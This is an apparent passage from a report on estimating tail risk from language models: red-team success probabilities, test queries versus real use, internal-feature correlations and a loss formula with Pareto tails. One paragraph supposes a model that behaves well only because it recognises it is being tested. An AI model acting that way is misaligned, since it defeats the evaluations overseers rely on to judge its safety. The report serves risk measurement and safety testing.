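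Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* adds that attackers may search with more resources than the testers had. It suggests treating a *red team*, a group that attacks a system to find its flaws, as a random process with some probability of success. Developers could estimate that probability even if most searches fail, and the test would then account for attackers who adapt. The estimate would apply only to attackers whose skill and resources are similar to the red team's.

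Ordinary users can also differ from test users, and the effect of rewording shows that even small differences matter. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release. Researchers could test how well this works by leaving out whole topics, languages or months and then forecasting them, which would be harder than using a random split and more informative about real deployments.

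Developers can handle changes to the model itself more easily, though this takes extra work, by repeating the measurements for every new version and updating their forecasts from monitored use. But the experiments described here mostly concern single answers, whereas an AI agent takes many steps and can change its surroundings as it works. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their formula to longer conversations, which would also require a realistic simulation of the user.

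More test queries would not help if a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, since it would recognise those queries too. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the risk from the model's internal structure, without having to find a query that triggers the behaviour. Such an estimate depends on how the model's internal features are correlated. For example, a catastrophic action might require 20 features to be active together, each of which is active 1% of the time. Its probability would be 1 in 10^40 if the features were independent, but 1 in 100 if they always occurred together. The Center's methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

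### From a behaviour to a loss

The yearly rate of losses above x from a harmful behaviour is

λ(x) = N · p · h · P(X > x),

where N is the number of queries a year, p is their average elicitation probability, h is the share of the resulting outputs that lead to a loss, and X is the size of that loss. The tests of language models estimate only p and its distribution across queries. The ξ of zero in the straight-line method describes scores, so it is not evidence that losses have a light tail.

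As in Perrier's lookalike model, the tail matters more than the frequency for the largest losses. Suppose a model's harmful outputs cause one loss of at least $1 million a year, and the sizes of these losses follow a Pareto distribution. A loss above $1 billion then occurs once in 32 years if the tail index is 0.5, and once in a million years if it is 2. A 50-fold error in the frequency changes either figure only 50-fold.

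The formula is also misleading if an analyst estimates each term separately and overlooks how they are related. The people who try hardest to get a harmful answer may also be the most able to use it. The outputs they get would then cause larger losses than the average harmful output.

Further testing could improve the estimate of h. The harm classifier that Angell and colleagues used for dangerous requests grades how useful an answer would be to a malicious person, and controlled trials could measure whether such answers actually help people complete a task. The size of the largest losses is much harder to test, because it depends on what people do with the answer and how well others limit the damage. The Alignment Research Center's approach would need a reliable way to detect when a model's action would cause large-scale harm, which the Center does not yet know how to build.
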